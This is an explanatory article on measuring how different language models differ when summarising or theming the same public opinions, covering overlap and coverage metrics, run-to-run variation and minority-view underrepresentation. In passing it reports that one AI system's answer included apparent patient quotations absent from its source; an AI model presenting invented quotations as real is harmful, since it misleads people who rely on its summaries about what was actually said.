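# How summaries and consensus statements differ when different language models, or versions of one model, process the same opinions

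## What is being compared, and how is a difference between two summaries measured?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to the text it receives. Governments, researchers and companies use these models to get through more writing than a small team could read closely, such as replies to a public consultation, comments on a draft regulation or complaints from customers. The organiser gives the model the opinions and an instruction, called the prompt, and gets back a short summary or consensus statement. Several companies offer suitable models and release new versions every few months. Two offices could therefore give the same opinions to different models and present the same minister with different accounts of public opinion. There are several easy ways to go wrong when measuring how much such accounts differ.

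Models turn opinions into three kinds of product. An opinion summary reports what a set of participants said, including where they disagree. Canada's innovation ministry published short summaries after its 2025–2026 consultation on a national AI strategy, which drew more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines two of them, which the ministry had drafted with the help of several language models. A theme list names the arguments and concerns in the responses and counts how many responses raise each. Theme generation draws up the list, and theme mapping then assigns each response to themes on it. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that US federal agencies are bringing in language models to sort public comments in this way, and companies do much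 the same with customer feedback. A consensus statement is a text that a model drafts from group members' individual opinions for them to endorse together. Google DeepMind's experimental Habermas Machine drafts such statements for small groups.

Leaving some participants' concern out of a summary is a failure to report it, but a consensus statement may leave it out because the other participants would not sign a statement that included it. A low score on a measure built for summaries therefore does not prove that a consensus statement is bad.

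In an invented example, a city asks residents about a planned bus lane and receives 100 opinions. Sixty support the lane (theme A), thirty oppose it (theme B), and ten take no side but ask how wheelchair users will get from the kerb to the bus (theme C). The city gives all 100 opinions to each of two models, P and Q.

Model P's summary: "Most residents support the bus lane. A substantial minority oppose it."

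Model Q's summary: "Most residents support the bus lane. A substantial minority oppose it. Some ask how wheelchair users will board."

### Where the difference could come from

The two texts may differ because P tends to leave out small groups and Q does not, but four other things could also have produced the difference.

The prompts may have differed. An instruction to report "the main positions" invites a shorter list than an instruction to report "every concern raised".

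The snapshot, meaning the fixed, dated version of a model, may have differed too, since a single product name can cover several. Even a matching name doesn't guarantee the same model, because the companies that run models for customers sometimes compress them to save money or alter them without notice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the output of the files Meta had released, and found detectable differences in 11 of the services.

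Summaries can also differ by chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, roughly a word, and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same snapshot can therefore answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, which is called run-to-run variation. Users can set the randomness, or "temperature", to zero, so that the program always takes the most likely continuation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this hides the uncertainty without removing it, since the program gives one answer even where the model assigned similar probabilities to several alternatives. Answers can still vary at zero, because the way servers divide up and batch the arithmetic adds small differences.

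Finally, researchers have to express the difference between two texts as a number, often with the help of another model, and different methods of measurement can give different numbers for the same two texts.

Researchers have measured how much these sources contribute, though mostly on other tasks. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each combination. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the prompt for 36%, and repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model for 11%. The remaining 12% came from particular models responding unusually to particular prompts. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variance and repeated runs for 34%. Messing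 examined safety ratings that language models gave to chatbot answers. The choice of judging model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than half a percent.

None of these percentages applies to opinions about a bus lane. They do show that the sources of variation have no fixed order of importance, since the prompt mattered a great deal for one outcome and hardly at all for another in the same experiment. A study of opinion summaries therefore has to vary each source itself. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) has a usable template for questions with numerical answers. Each model answers the same question ten times, and the standard deviation of those answers is the sampling noise. It then answers thirty rewordings at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of those answers is the prompt effect. The standard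 deviation of the models' average answers is the spread between models. All three are in the same unit, so they can be compared directly. A model that refuses to answer gets no noise figure, because a zero would make refusal look like perfect stability.

One summary from P and one from Q cannot show whether the models differ, because the same model can produce different summaries from run to run. Suppose the two models behave identically, and each mentions wheelchair access in half of its runs. If the organiser runs each model once, there is a 50% chance that only one summary will mention it, which would look like a difference between the models. Single runs can also miss a large difference. If Q mentions wheelchair access in nine runs out of ten and P in five out of ten, the two summaries will still match on this point half the time.

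### Comparing two lists of themes

Comparing repeated runs requires a distance, a number that measures how far apart two outputs are. For theme lists, the usual starting point is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of themes the two lists share divided by the number of distinct themes across both. If P's list is S = {A, B} and Q's list is T = {A, B, C}, the overlap is 2/3.

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T| = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

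The F1 score divides twice the shared themes by the combined length of the lists.

F1(S, T) = 2 |S ∩ T| / (|S| + |T|) = 4/5 = 0.8

Jaccard similarity (J) and F1 both run from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). For two lists, either score can be calculated from the other, since F1 = 2J / (1 + J). The same overlap gives a higher F1 than Jaccard score, except at 0 and 1, so a gap between one study's Jaccard and another's F1 can come from the choice of measure alone.

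F1 can also be defined as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If Q's list is the reference, P's list has a precision of 1, because everything on it is also on Q's list, and a recall of 2/3, because it includes two of Q's three themes. F1 alone doesn't show which of the two is low. For Canada's summary on education, Mahajan found 77% of the summary's key phrases in the responses but only 13% of the responses' key phrases in the summary. The F1 of 0.225 would be the same if those percentages were swapped. Some of the low recall is unavoidable, because six sentences cannot hold the 2,272 key phrases in the responses.

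Neither measure accounts for how many people expressed a theme. If P had omitted the sixty supporters and kept the wheelchair question, the scores would still be 2/3 and 0.8.

Differences in wording cause a more serious problem. Suppose Q had labelled theme B "loss of parking" where P wrote "opposition". A program that compares the raw labels now finds one shared theme out of four, so Jaccard falls to 1/4 and F1 to 0.4, although both labels describe the views of the same thirty residents. This also happens with real labels. Najera and colleagues gave four models the same prompt and a comment against a US rule on what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models labelled it "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", so the raw labels have no overlap. Najera and colleagues list the comment as a case of deep disagreement between the models, but another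 reader might think the four labels describe roughly the same concern.

The remedy is to match themes by meaning before counting them. An embedding model turns each label into a vector, a long list of numbers. Labels with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The analyst pairs up labels whose similarity exceeds some threshold, and the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, compared repeated theme lists from one model and reported 1 − F1 after matching, a distance they call churn. With thresholds of 0.76, 0.82 and 0.90, the same lists gave a churn of 0.357, 0.552 and 0.812.

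Matching can also group opposing arguments together. The embedding model that Najera and colleagues used put "healthy food access", an argument for the rule, in the same cluster as "reduced food access", an argument against it, and the researchers had to separate the two by hand. Moving their clustering threshold one step in either direction changed the number of clusters from 52 to 66 or 36.

Some lists cannot be matched one to one. If Q splits support for the lane into "faster buses" and "cleaner air", one of them may have no partner and be scored as disagreement. *Position* (2025), a paper on analyzing clinical interviews, allows for theme sets that overlap only partly and recommends finding the best overall pairing before scoring. It also warns that results from different embedding models are hard to compare across studies.

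Theme lists come with counts, and two further measures describe how the counts spread. Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of responses in theme i. It is zero when every response falls under one theme, and highest when all themes are the same size. Q's list, with counts of 60, 30 and 10, has an entropy of 1.30 bits. P's list, with 60 and 30, has 0.92. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between the counts:

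G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of responses in theme i and n is the number of themes. A value of 0 means equal counts, and values near 1 mean that one theme holds almost all the responses. Q's list scores 0.33 and P's scores 0.17. P's list, which lost the ten residents, scores as more equal because it no longer has a small theme. If the lost theme is included with a count of zero, P's Gini coefficient rises to 0.44 and Q's list becomes the more equal one. An analyst who reports a Gini coefficient therefore has to say whether it includes empty themes.

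Neither measure depends on what the themes are about. A list with 60 responses on noise, 30 on cost and 10 on trees would have exactly the same entropy and Gini as Q. If two models score differently on either measure, they organised the responses differently, but equal scores are only weak evidence that they organised them the same way.

### Comparing a summary with the opinions behind it

Prose summaries have no ready-made list to compare, and the organiser usually wants to know something more direct anyway, namely whether a given resident's view got in. Coverage is an attempt at this. The analyst embeds each opinion and each sentence of the summary, and gives each participant the similarity of the closest sentence:

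c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

where eᵢ is the embedding of participant i's opinion and sⱼ that of sentence j. Mahajan counts participants as excluded if their coverage lies more than one standard deviation below the average. As a reference point for the average itself, Mahajan also draws six participants at random, treats their texts as if they were the summary, and repeats this 2,000 times. That baseline is probably a little generous to the random draw, since one resident's writing resembles another's in style as well as in content.

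In the bus-lane example, plausible coverage scores under P's summary are 0.80 for the supporters, 0.75 for the opponents and 0.35 for the ten people in the wheelchair group. The average is 0.74 and the cut-off 0.61, so the ten are correctly counted as excluded. Under Q's summary, the ten rise to 0.78 and the other scores stay the same. The average rises to 0.78, but the scores are now so close together that the cut-off rises to 0.76, and the thirty opponents count as excluded even though their coverage hasn't changed. An analyst can use a cut-off that moves with the summary to rank participants within that summary, but must fix one cut-off for both models to compare them. Mahajan's ranking of groups stayed the same for cut-offs between half a standard deviation and two, so the ranking deserves more trust than any single exclusion rate.

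Coverage has other blind spots:

- It cannot tell omission from fair generalisation. Mahajan's example is a participant who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and a summary that mentions concerns about job displacement. The similarity is only moderate, yet the view is there.
- It can miss the direction of an argument, for the same reason that "healthy" and "reduced" food access ended up in one cluster. An opponent of the bus lane may get a good score from a sentence in favour of it.
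- It rewards length. Another sentence can raise a participant's best match and can never lower it, so a model that writes longer summaries has an advantage before anyone looks at the content.
- It depends on the embedding model. When Mahajan swapped in two others, the ranking of individual participants correlated with the original at between 0.665 and 0.857, and between 9% and 14% of participants changed sides between "excluded" and "included".

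The alternative is to ask people how well a summary captures their own opinion, and their rating is called a representativeness score. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 4,500 people in the United States each wrote down an opinion on a public question, read a model's summary of other people's opinions on it, and answered the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" on a five-point scale from "not represented" to "fully represented". Six people rated each summary. Zhu and colleagues then trained a judge model, which scores summaries in place of human raters, to predict such ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy is discussed with the evidence on minority views.

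The judge model also learned from side-by-side comparisons of summaries, and the researchers extended the rating scale at both ends to make room for them. A human rating of 1 became 0.25 and a rating of 5 became 0.75, so one step on the raters' scale is worth 0.125. Because the human ratings span only half of the 0-to-1 scale, differences on it are about twice as large as they seem.

To compare groups, Zhu and colleagues subtract one average from another:

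gap = (average score of everyone else) − (average score of the minority)

If the ten wheelchair respondents average 0.40 and the other ninety average 0.60, the gap is 0.20, or a little over one and a half steps. The overall average, 0.58, would not show this gap on its own. The score also doesn't measure whether a summary gives each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A summary that gave the ten residents half its length might satisfy them completely and still mislead the council about what most people wanted. Because each rater judged a summary against an opinion that nobody else rated, a low score may reflect a bad summary or a strict rater.

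### Subtracting a model's distance from itself

The distance between two runs of the same model will seldom be zero, whichever measure the analyst picks. Bagal and colleagues tested this for theme lists. They asked eight models three questions about the same 100 items of customer feedback, such as the top five reasons for writing in, and repeated each question ten times. Churn between runs of the same model averaged 0.616 for the steadiest model and 0.877 for the least steady. At 0.616, about two themes in five recur from one run to the next. The feedback came from one company's private files, the threshold for a match was fairly strict, and short "top five" lists probably exaggerate the effect, because a theme that slips from fifth place to sixth drops off the list. The baseline also varies between batches of runs, since the model that scored 0.616 scored 0.552 on the same 100 items in a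 second batch. Still, comparing a single list from each of two of these models would have shown a large difference whether or not the models differed. Bagal and colleagues add that stability does not indicate correctness, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Models look far more consistent on other measures. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) ran three models six times each on one interview transcript and reports cosine similarities between runs mostly from 0.78 to 0.91 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the contrast with Bagal and colleagues may come from the choice of measure, because two texts about the same interview tend to be similar whatever themes they pick out. A figure for run-to-run variation is useful only when compared with a between-model figure from the same measure, opinions and prompt.

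The correction subtracts the average distance between runs of the same model from the average distance between runs of different models. If each model summarises the bus-lane opinions ten times, there are 45 pairs of runs within P, 45 within Q and 100 pairs with one run from each. Real runs also split, merge and rename the smaller themes, so the distances vary more than the two short summaries suggest. The average distance might be 0.10 within P, 0.12 within Q and 0.25 between them.

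excess = D(P, Q) − ½ [D(P, P) + D(Q, Q)] = 0.25 − ½ (0.10 + 0.12) = 0.14

So 0.11 of the original 0.25, or 44%, is no more than the models' distance from themselves. The remaining 0.14 is the between-model variation.

Gao and colleagues use the same logic to test whether an online service is running the model it advertises. They add the average similarity within each of two sets of outputs, then subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. With similarity defined as 1 minus distance, the bus-lane figures give 0.28, exactly double the excess. This test also needs a baseline, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this kind of distance can be quite large between two copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider.

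An excess of 0.14 could still be luck, which a permutation test can check. The analyst pools all twenty summaries, shuffles the labels P and Q among them, recomputes the excess, and repeats this many times. If the shuffled labels rarely produce an excess of 0.14 or more, the original excess probably reflects a difference between the models. The test also requires a minimum number of runs. With two runs of each model, there are only three ways to divide the four outputs into pairs, so even the most extreme result turns up by chance one time in three. Three runs of each give ten divisions, and four give 35. For a single set of opinions, the test therefore needs at least four runs per model to reach the customary 5% level, however different the models are.

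Two models nearly always phrase things differently, so a significant result is also easy to get if the measure is sensitive to wording. Gao and colleagues compared texts character by character, with about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, and could tell almost any two models apart every time. The exceptions were closely related Llama models, which they sometimes could not distinguish. The organiser of the bus-lane consultation cares about how large the excess is on a measure that tracks content, and whether it persists when the prompt changes. Even then, the figure does not identify which theme changed. To find out, somebody has to go back to the runs and count how many summaries mention each theme. Wheelchair access, for example, might appear in two of P's ten summaries and in nine of Q's.

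## Do different models find different themes in the same comments?

Different models do find different themes in the same comments. When four models labelled the same 1,260 public comments in their own words, they had almost no labels in common, though much of that gap is probably due to models using different words for the same theme. The same models still disagreed about most of the comments when they had to choose from one list of categories. Chance does not explain the disagreement, because each model's accuracy barely changed from run to run.

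### Labels in the models' own words

Najera and colleagues used the comments from a US Department of Agriculture docket on what shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, which help people on low incomes pay for groceries. The rule affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million recipients. Agencies already face the choice of model. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) count at least seven agencies that report using AI tools to help analyse comments.

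Each model had to label every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and give its main argument in one or two words. The researchers worded this task in five ways, from a bare instruction to one with reasons and examples, and ran each wording once on each model. They then ran a different prompt, with a list of 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up for the same docket in 2018, ten times on each model. They labelled 150 of the comments themselves to score the answers.

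| Model | Distinct labels in its own words: average of five prompts (range) | Support or oppose correct, same prompts | Correct category from the list of 17: average of ten runs ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 237 (196–288) | 92.7% | 63% ± 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 232 (204–274) | 93.5% | 70% ± 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 162 (122–190) | 94.3% | 55% ± 3 |
| Mistral Medium | 137 (122–145) | 95.6% | 41% ± 2 |

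GPT-5.4 and Gemini sorted the comments much more finely than the other two models. Their average entropy was 6.0 bits, equivalent to 64 themes of equal size, while Mistral's was 5.16 bits, equivalent to 36. The prompt also affected the number of labels. GPT-5.4 produced 288 labels with the bare instruction and 196 with the most detailed one, a difference nearly as large as the gap between its average count and Mistral's. The same change of prompt raised Gemini's count from 237 to 274.

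Different models' lists shared few labels. The average Jaccard overlap between two models' lists was 0.03, and 97% of the pairs fell below 0.08. For lists as long as GPT-5.4's and Mistral's, an overlap of 0.03 is about 11 shared labels. Two lists from the same model under different prompts had an average overlap of 0.13, which is about 55 shared labels if both lists are as long as GPT-5.4's.

The choice of model has a smaller effect than it appears from these figures. Converted to distances, they are 0.97 between models and 0.87 between differently worded prompts to the same model, a difference of only 0.10. Because each wording ran only once, the 0.87 also includes an unknown amount of run-to-run variation. The overlap compares raw labels, so synonyms for the same theme lower it.

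Najera and colleagues also compared the models comment by comment, as part of what they call an Interpretive Audit Pipeline. Each model's vote on a comment is the theme it assigned most often across its runs. The researchers use the votes to sort the comments into four classes, so that human readers can concentrate on those where the models differ. With open-ended labels, all four models agreed on 18 comments (1.4%). The models split between two themes on 13.9% and among three or four on 78.3%. On the remaining 6.3%, they disagreed about whether the writer supported the rule.

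The researchers take a three- or four-way split as a sign that the comment makes several arguments at once, which is probably true of many comments. But their own example of such a split is the comment labelled with near-synonyms such as "Reduced Access" and "Access Loss", so 78.3% is better treated as an upper limit on disagreement about content. They reply that the models' labels still fall into different clusters after a program merges paraphrases. However, the clustering they describe covers only 40 comments, 30 of them drawn from classes in which the models disagreed.

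The prompt also allowed only one main argument per comment. Two models might find the same three arguments in a comment but rank a different one first. This would still change what the minister sees, because the other two arguments are not counted.

Evaluators typically test whether a model can tell support from opposition, which would not have revealed any of these differences. Every model here could do it 93% to 96% of the time. Mistral did best on that test but worst at picking the right category from the list. An office that relied on the test would therefore have chosen the model least able to sort the arguments, based on a margin of about four comments in 150.

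Labelling comments one at a time is also not quite the same as generating themes. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same 15 workplace interviews on each of six topics and asked for at most 30 themes per topic. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 themes and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 25. On workload, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had five themes, including working hours, stress, and protected time and recovery. GPT-4.1 had three, and one of them, on fragmented work and task switching, has no obvious counterpart among Opus's five. A manager could not use GPT-4.1's list to count how many staff lacked time to recover.

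Longer lists did not reliably cover more of the material. DeepSeek's 25 themes left about a third of the interview passages without a theme, while Opus's 22 left about a quarter, although some passages may lack a theme only because the model's output failed. Each model produced only one list per topic, so any particular theme could be due to chance. The difference in list length is less likely to be, because it is averaged over six topics.

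### One list for every model

The runs with the 17 categories rule out most alternative explanations. Every model received the same comments, prompt and category names. Each label was scored on whether it matched the human one, so the scoring needed no embedding model or threshold. Across the ten repetitions, a model's score varied by chance by one to three percentage points. The gap between Gemini's 70% and Mistral's 41% is roughly ten times the largest chance variation.

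A 29-point gap means the two models put at least 29% of the 150 comments in different categories. This is the clearest evidence on public comments that the choice of model affects the results by more than chance would.

The exact size of the gaps is less certain. The standard deviations come from repeated runs on the same 150 comments and don't show how the models would do on another 150. Of the 1,260 comments, 475 are near-copies of nine campaign letters. If the 150 contain them in the same proportion, each letter appears about six times, and a model that misclassifies one letter loses about four points. Two letters could therefore account for the seven-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium are also older than the other two models, so part of the spread may reflect age. An office choosing between two models of the same generation might see a smaller difference.

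Tamme and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews. They had all eight models apply the lists that Opus had drawn up to 13,166 passages from 668 interviews, three times each, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeated runs of the same model scored between 0.78 and 0.91, averaging 0.84. Different models scored about 0.69 with one another. Disagreement, or 1 − α, was therefore 0.31 between models and 0.16 between runs of the same model, so run-to-run variation accounts for roughly half of the disagreement between models. The other half is between-model variation, though some of it may come from differences in settings, which the researchers could not make the same for every model.

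Using models from a single company made little difference to agreement. The four Anthropic models had an average alpha of 0.71 with one another, compared with 0.68 for the four models from other companies. An Anthropic model had also written the list.

### Does a fixed list settle disagreement or hide it?

With the 17 categories, all four models in the SNAP study agreed on 29.9% of comments, up from 1.4%. Three- and four-way splits fell from 78.3% to 12.4%, while two-way splits rose from 13.9% to 49.0%.

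Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses disagreement without resolving it. One convenience-store worker wrote that the shop also serves customers who don't use SNAP, and that minimum quantities would leave perishable food to spoil. This comment could be listed under perishability or costs to business. Even if all four models pick the same category, the count leaves out the other objection. The list also reduces detail, as entropy fell to about 2.3 bits, equivalent to about five themes of equal size.

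But a shared list also removes differences that are only in wording. For example, "Reduced Access" and "Access Loss" both fit the listed category "Reduced Food Access".

The experiment cannot show which effect is larger, because the researchers did not sort the models' free labels into the 17 categories to see how much agreement was already there. Some of the rise in agreement may also come from how the votes were collected. With the list, a model's vote is its most common answer to ten identical prompts, which averages out much of the chance variation. Its open-ended vote comes from five different wordings of the prompt, run once each.

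Disagreement over whether writers supported the rule rose slightly, from 6.3% to 8.7%, possibly because the models had to find the best category first and then copy the position attached to it. On this list, "Food access" is a supporters' category and "Reduced Food Access" is an opponents' category, so a model that files an opponent's worry about access under "Food access" also records the writer as a supporter.

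The models chose from the same list of names, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the disagreement that remained. Some of it may come from the list itself, which has separate supporting categories for food access, access to healthy food, nutrition, health, and the relationship between nutrition and health. A comment that the rule will help poor families eat better could reasonably go under several of these.

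With sharper categories, models can agree almost completely. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 code survey answers from Microsoft developers. Two researchers had first split, merged and removed themes and written examples of what did and did not belong under each. Alpha across the three models averaged 0.94 and ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Some of this agreement is due to selection, because the team refined, merged or excluded themes with low agreement. The models could also assign several themes to one answer, so the task didn't require picking out the main argument.

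A fixed list can therefore greatly reduce the effect of the model on theme mapping, but only on that step, and only if the categories are distinct and the model can choose more than one. If a model also wrote the list, its choices affect how every comment is categorized, and high agreement in the mapping will not reveal them.

Older models differed widely in the themes they found. In *MIMDE* (2024), Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues asked 20 models to extract themes from about 1,000 people's answers to five consultation-style questions, such as whether to ban parking on pavements. The models found between 46% and 80% of the themes that humans had identified, according to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). A model cannot map a response to a theme it never listed, and the highest F1 score for mapping responses to themes was only 0.45.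 Current models probably miss fewer themes.

### When models and a reader could revise their labels

Najera and colleagues also tested whether the models' disagreements could help a human reader. After removing duplicate campaign letters, they drew 40 comments, ten from each of the four classes. Each model and one annotator labelled every comment independently. In a second round, the researchers gave each model all four models' labels, with its own marked, and had it label each comment again. The annotator saw a merged list of the models' labels from both rounds, with supporting quotations.

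After the first round, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed their theme labels for 9 of the 40 comments, always to a theme that another labeller had already named. Mistral and Llama each changed 17 labels. Six of Mistral's replacements and twelve of Llama's matched no theme from the first round. The annotator changed 21 labels, choosing a theme that a model had named for twelve of them and a new theme for the other nine.

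Some of the annotator's revisions look like improvements. The annotator first labelled a trainee dietitian's comment "Proposal improves health of less-affluent people". After seeing a quotation that a model had picked out, the annotator realised this was too narrow and changed the label to refer to the health of the population. But seeing other labels did not reliably make the labellers agree more. On a short comment in favour of fresh food in "food deserts", the number of distinct framings rose from two to four.

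The researchers stress that the annotator often introduced framings that none of the models had produced, but the nine cases are weak evidence for this. The researchers used only one annotator. They asked the annotator for a phrase but the models for one or two words, and longer labels have more room to differ. The counts also depend on how the researchers grouped the labels. Merging some clusters by hand reduced the number of second-round labels that counted as new from 20 to 12 for Llama and from 3 to 0 for GPT-5.4.

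Merging synonyms would not remove every difference between labels. For a letter from rural Wisconsin about families who rely on small local shops that accept SNAP, Gemini's first label was "Improves participant nutrition", and the annotator's was "Rule changes accelerate food insecurity". Gemini's label suggests that the rule will help these families, while the annotator's suggests that it will harm them.

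The audit is a more practical way to choose which comments people should reread when the models use a fixed list of labels. With open-ended labels, the models disagreed about 98.6% of the comments, so an agency would have to reread nearly all of them. With the list, it could focus on the 266 comments, about a fifth of the total, where the models split three or four ways or disagreed over support.

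### Other questions and other material

The SNAP comments come from a single docket on a technical subject, and models may diverge more or less on other material. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and a researcher independently read students' answers about what they liked in their AI learning aids. Each named six themes, and five of them matched. That comparison is between a person and a model, but it suggests that short lists of themes differ little when the question is narrow.

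Richer material leaves more room for models to differ. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) reports that GPT found 5 themes in one set of qualitative data, Gemini 7 and Claude 11, while the original human analysis found 12. Claude's output covered 7 of the human themes, Gemini's covered 5 and GPT's covered none. Each model also produced one new theme that the original researchers judged insightful, so even large differences between these lists are not necessarily errors.

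In a New Zealand trial on government consultations, Victoria University of Wellington and the ministries for business, education and primary industries used three different models to summarise and analyse public submissions. The project page for the *Artificial Intelligence* trial gives no findings.

People can also ask an AI system directly what others think. In *Lost in translation?*, a report from the health charity Picker, King and Hopson (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot three questions about hospital patients' experiences and compared the answers with England's 2024 NHS Adult Inpatient Survey. All four systems got the main results broadly right, including modest improvements in patients' experiences with staff and continuing problems with access and discharge.

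They differed in what they emphasised and in the explanations they added, such as pressure on services or recovery from the pandemic. They were least consistent about differences between groups of patients. They gave little or no attention to the physical environment of hospitals and several findings about particular groups. Patients' written comments were handled less well than the statistics, and one answer included what looked like patient quotations that were not in the source.

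This study cannot isolate the effect of the model, because each system found its own sources. King and Hopson think the sources explain little of the variation between answers, since the systems often cited the same organisations, but two systems can cite one organisation and draw on different pages. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also cited charities and other bodies that Copilot did not, and Copilot gave no citations for two of the three questions. Most of the cited pages were summaries, so some of the systems' omissions may have come from those pages. Each system answered each question once, on a single day in June 2026, so some of the differences between systems may be no larger than those between two answers from the same system.

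## Which minority views drop out, and does it depend on the model?

In the largest comparison so far, all 18 models represented unusual opinions slightly worse than other opinions, and the gap varied little between models. It is less clear whether the same people are represented poorly each time, because two models can have the same average while leaving out different groups. Studies of other material suggest that some groups are represented poorly whichever model writes the summary.

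### Eighteen models and 3,000 opinions

Zhu and colleagues' collection, DeliberationBank, holds 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Each of the 18 models wrote three summaries of every batch of 10 to 300 opinions. The judge model, trained on 3,600 of the human ratings, scored each summary against every opinion in the batch for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and whether the person who gave the opinion would approve of policymakers using the summary.

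The average of the four scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. The difference is just over half a step on the raters' five-point scale, or 0.4 of a step without the smallest model. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.005, so the larger differences are not due to chance, but models with similar scores often can't be told apart. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100 and then levelled off. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may score differently.

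### Who counts as a minority?

To look for gaps between groups, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI's effect on people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways.

One method was self-report, in which the researchers asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered yes counted as the minority, and those who answered no or weren't sure did not. This measures what people believe about others' opinions, so a supporter of the bus lane who wrongly thinks the rest of the city is against it would count as part of the minority.

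The other method uses only the text. A program looks for opinions whose embeddings have few others near them. The Local Outlier Factor, or LOF, compares how crowded an opinion's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

LOF(x) = (average density around the 20 nearest neighbours of x) / (density around x)

Density is 1 divided by the average distance to the 20 nearest opinions. The full formula also sets a minimum for each distance, so that near-duplicates don't distort the result. If an opinion is on average 0.5 away from its neighbours, its density is 2. If those neighbours are on average 0.2 away from theirs, their density is 5, and the opinion's LOF is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5. Ordinary opinions score around 1. LOF compares an opinion with its neighbours because people phrase some subjects in more varied ways than others, and a simple distance limit would flag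 everyone who wrote about a varied subject.

Before calculating LOF, the researchers sorted the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics. In each stance group, they counted the 10% of opinions with the highest scores as minority views. A small side in a debate therefore doesn't count as a minority. In the bus-lane example, the ten residents who asked about wheelchairs took no side, so the program would compare them only with one another, flag one, and count the other nine as part of the majority. Because the method always takes 10%, it also flags the same share of opinions whether a group nearly agrees or is deeply divided.

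The two methods pick out mostly different people. On both questions, fewer than 10% of the people identified by either method were identified by both, which is not much more than chance would produce. The published figures for tariffs imply that, out of 1,000 people, about 110 described themselves as a minority, 108 were outliers and 18 were both. About 12 would be expected to be both by chance. One self-described minority respondent was unsure about the effect of tariffs and wanted more data, which is a common view. One of the outliers used AI for help with fermenting kombucha and didn't consider this a minority opinion.

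A minority view can also mean an argument that few people make, which is probably what the organiser of a consultation would mean by it. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues, 2024) used that definition to test ChatGPT and several specialised programs. Both did worse on rare arguments, although they had different strengths. The standard benchmark for this task had left out rare arguments, so a program could do well on it without handling any.

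### A similar gap for every model

When the minority was identified by self-report, the gap in representativeness between the minority and everyone else reached 0.08 on tariffs, about two-thirds of a step on the raters' scale, and was about 0.02 on AI. When it was identified by outlier detection, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Which question shows the larger gap therefore depends on how the minority is defined. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the self-report gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people there held minority opinions, which made them easier for a model to overlook.

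The researchers then applied outlier detection to all ten questions, with 300 opinions on each. The gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models. It was about 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size, so group size does not explain the result.

All 18 models represented unusual opinions less well than other opinions, by roughly a quarter to a third of a step. This gap differed by less than a tenth of a step between the best and worst models, so switching models would do very little to close it. The choice of model made more difference to how well a summary represented people in general, where the best and worst models were at least 0.05 apart. A person with an unusual opinion may therefore get a higher score from the best model than a typical person gets from the worst.

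It is harder to say how much of the gap the models cause. The method selects outliers because few other opinions resemble them, so any short summary of the common arguments will match them less closely, and a careful human summary would probably have a gap too. The random groups don't test for this because they consist mostly of ordinary opinions. A gap of zero would not always be desirable either, since a six-sentence summary of how AI has changed people's lives could include the kombucha only by leaving out something that matters to more people.

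This objection is weaker for self-reported minorities, whose opinions were mostly ordinary. Zhu and colleagues think these people may lose out because they express themselves less confidently or clearly.

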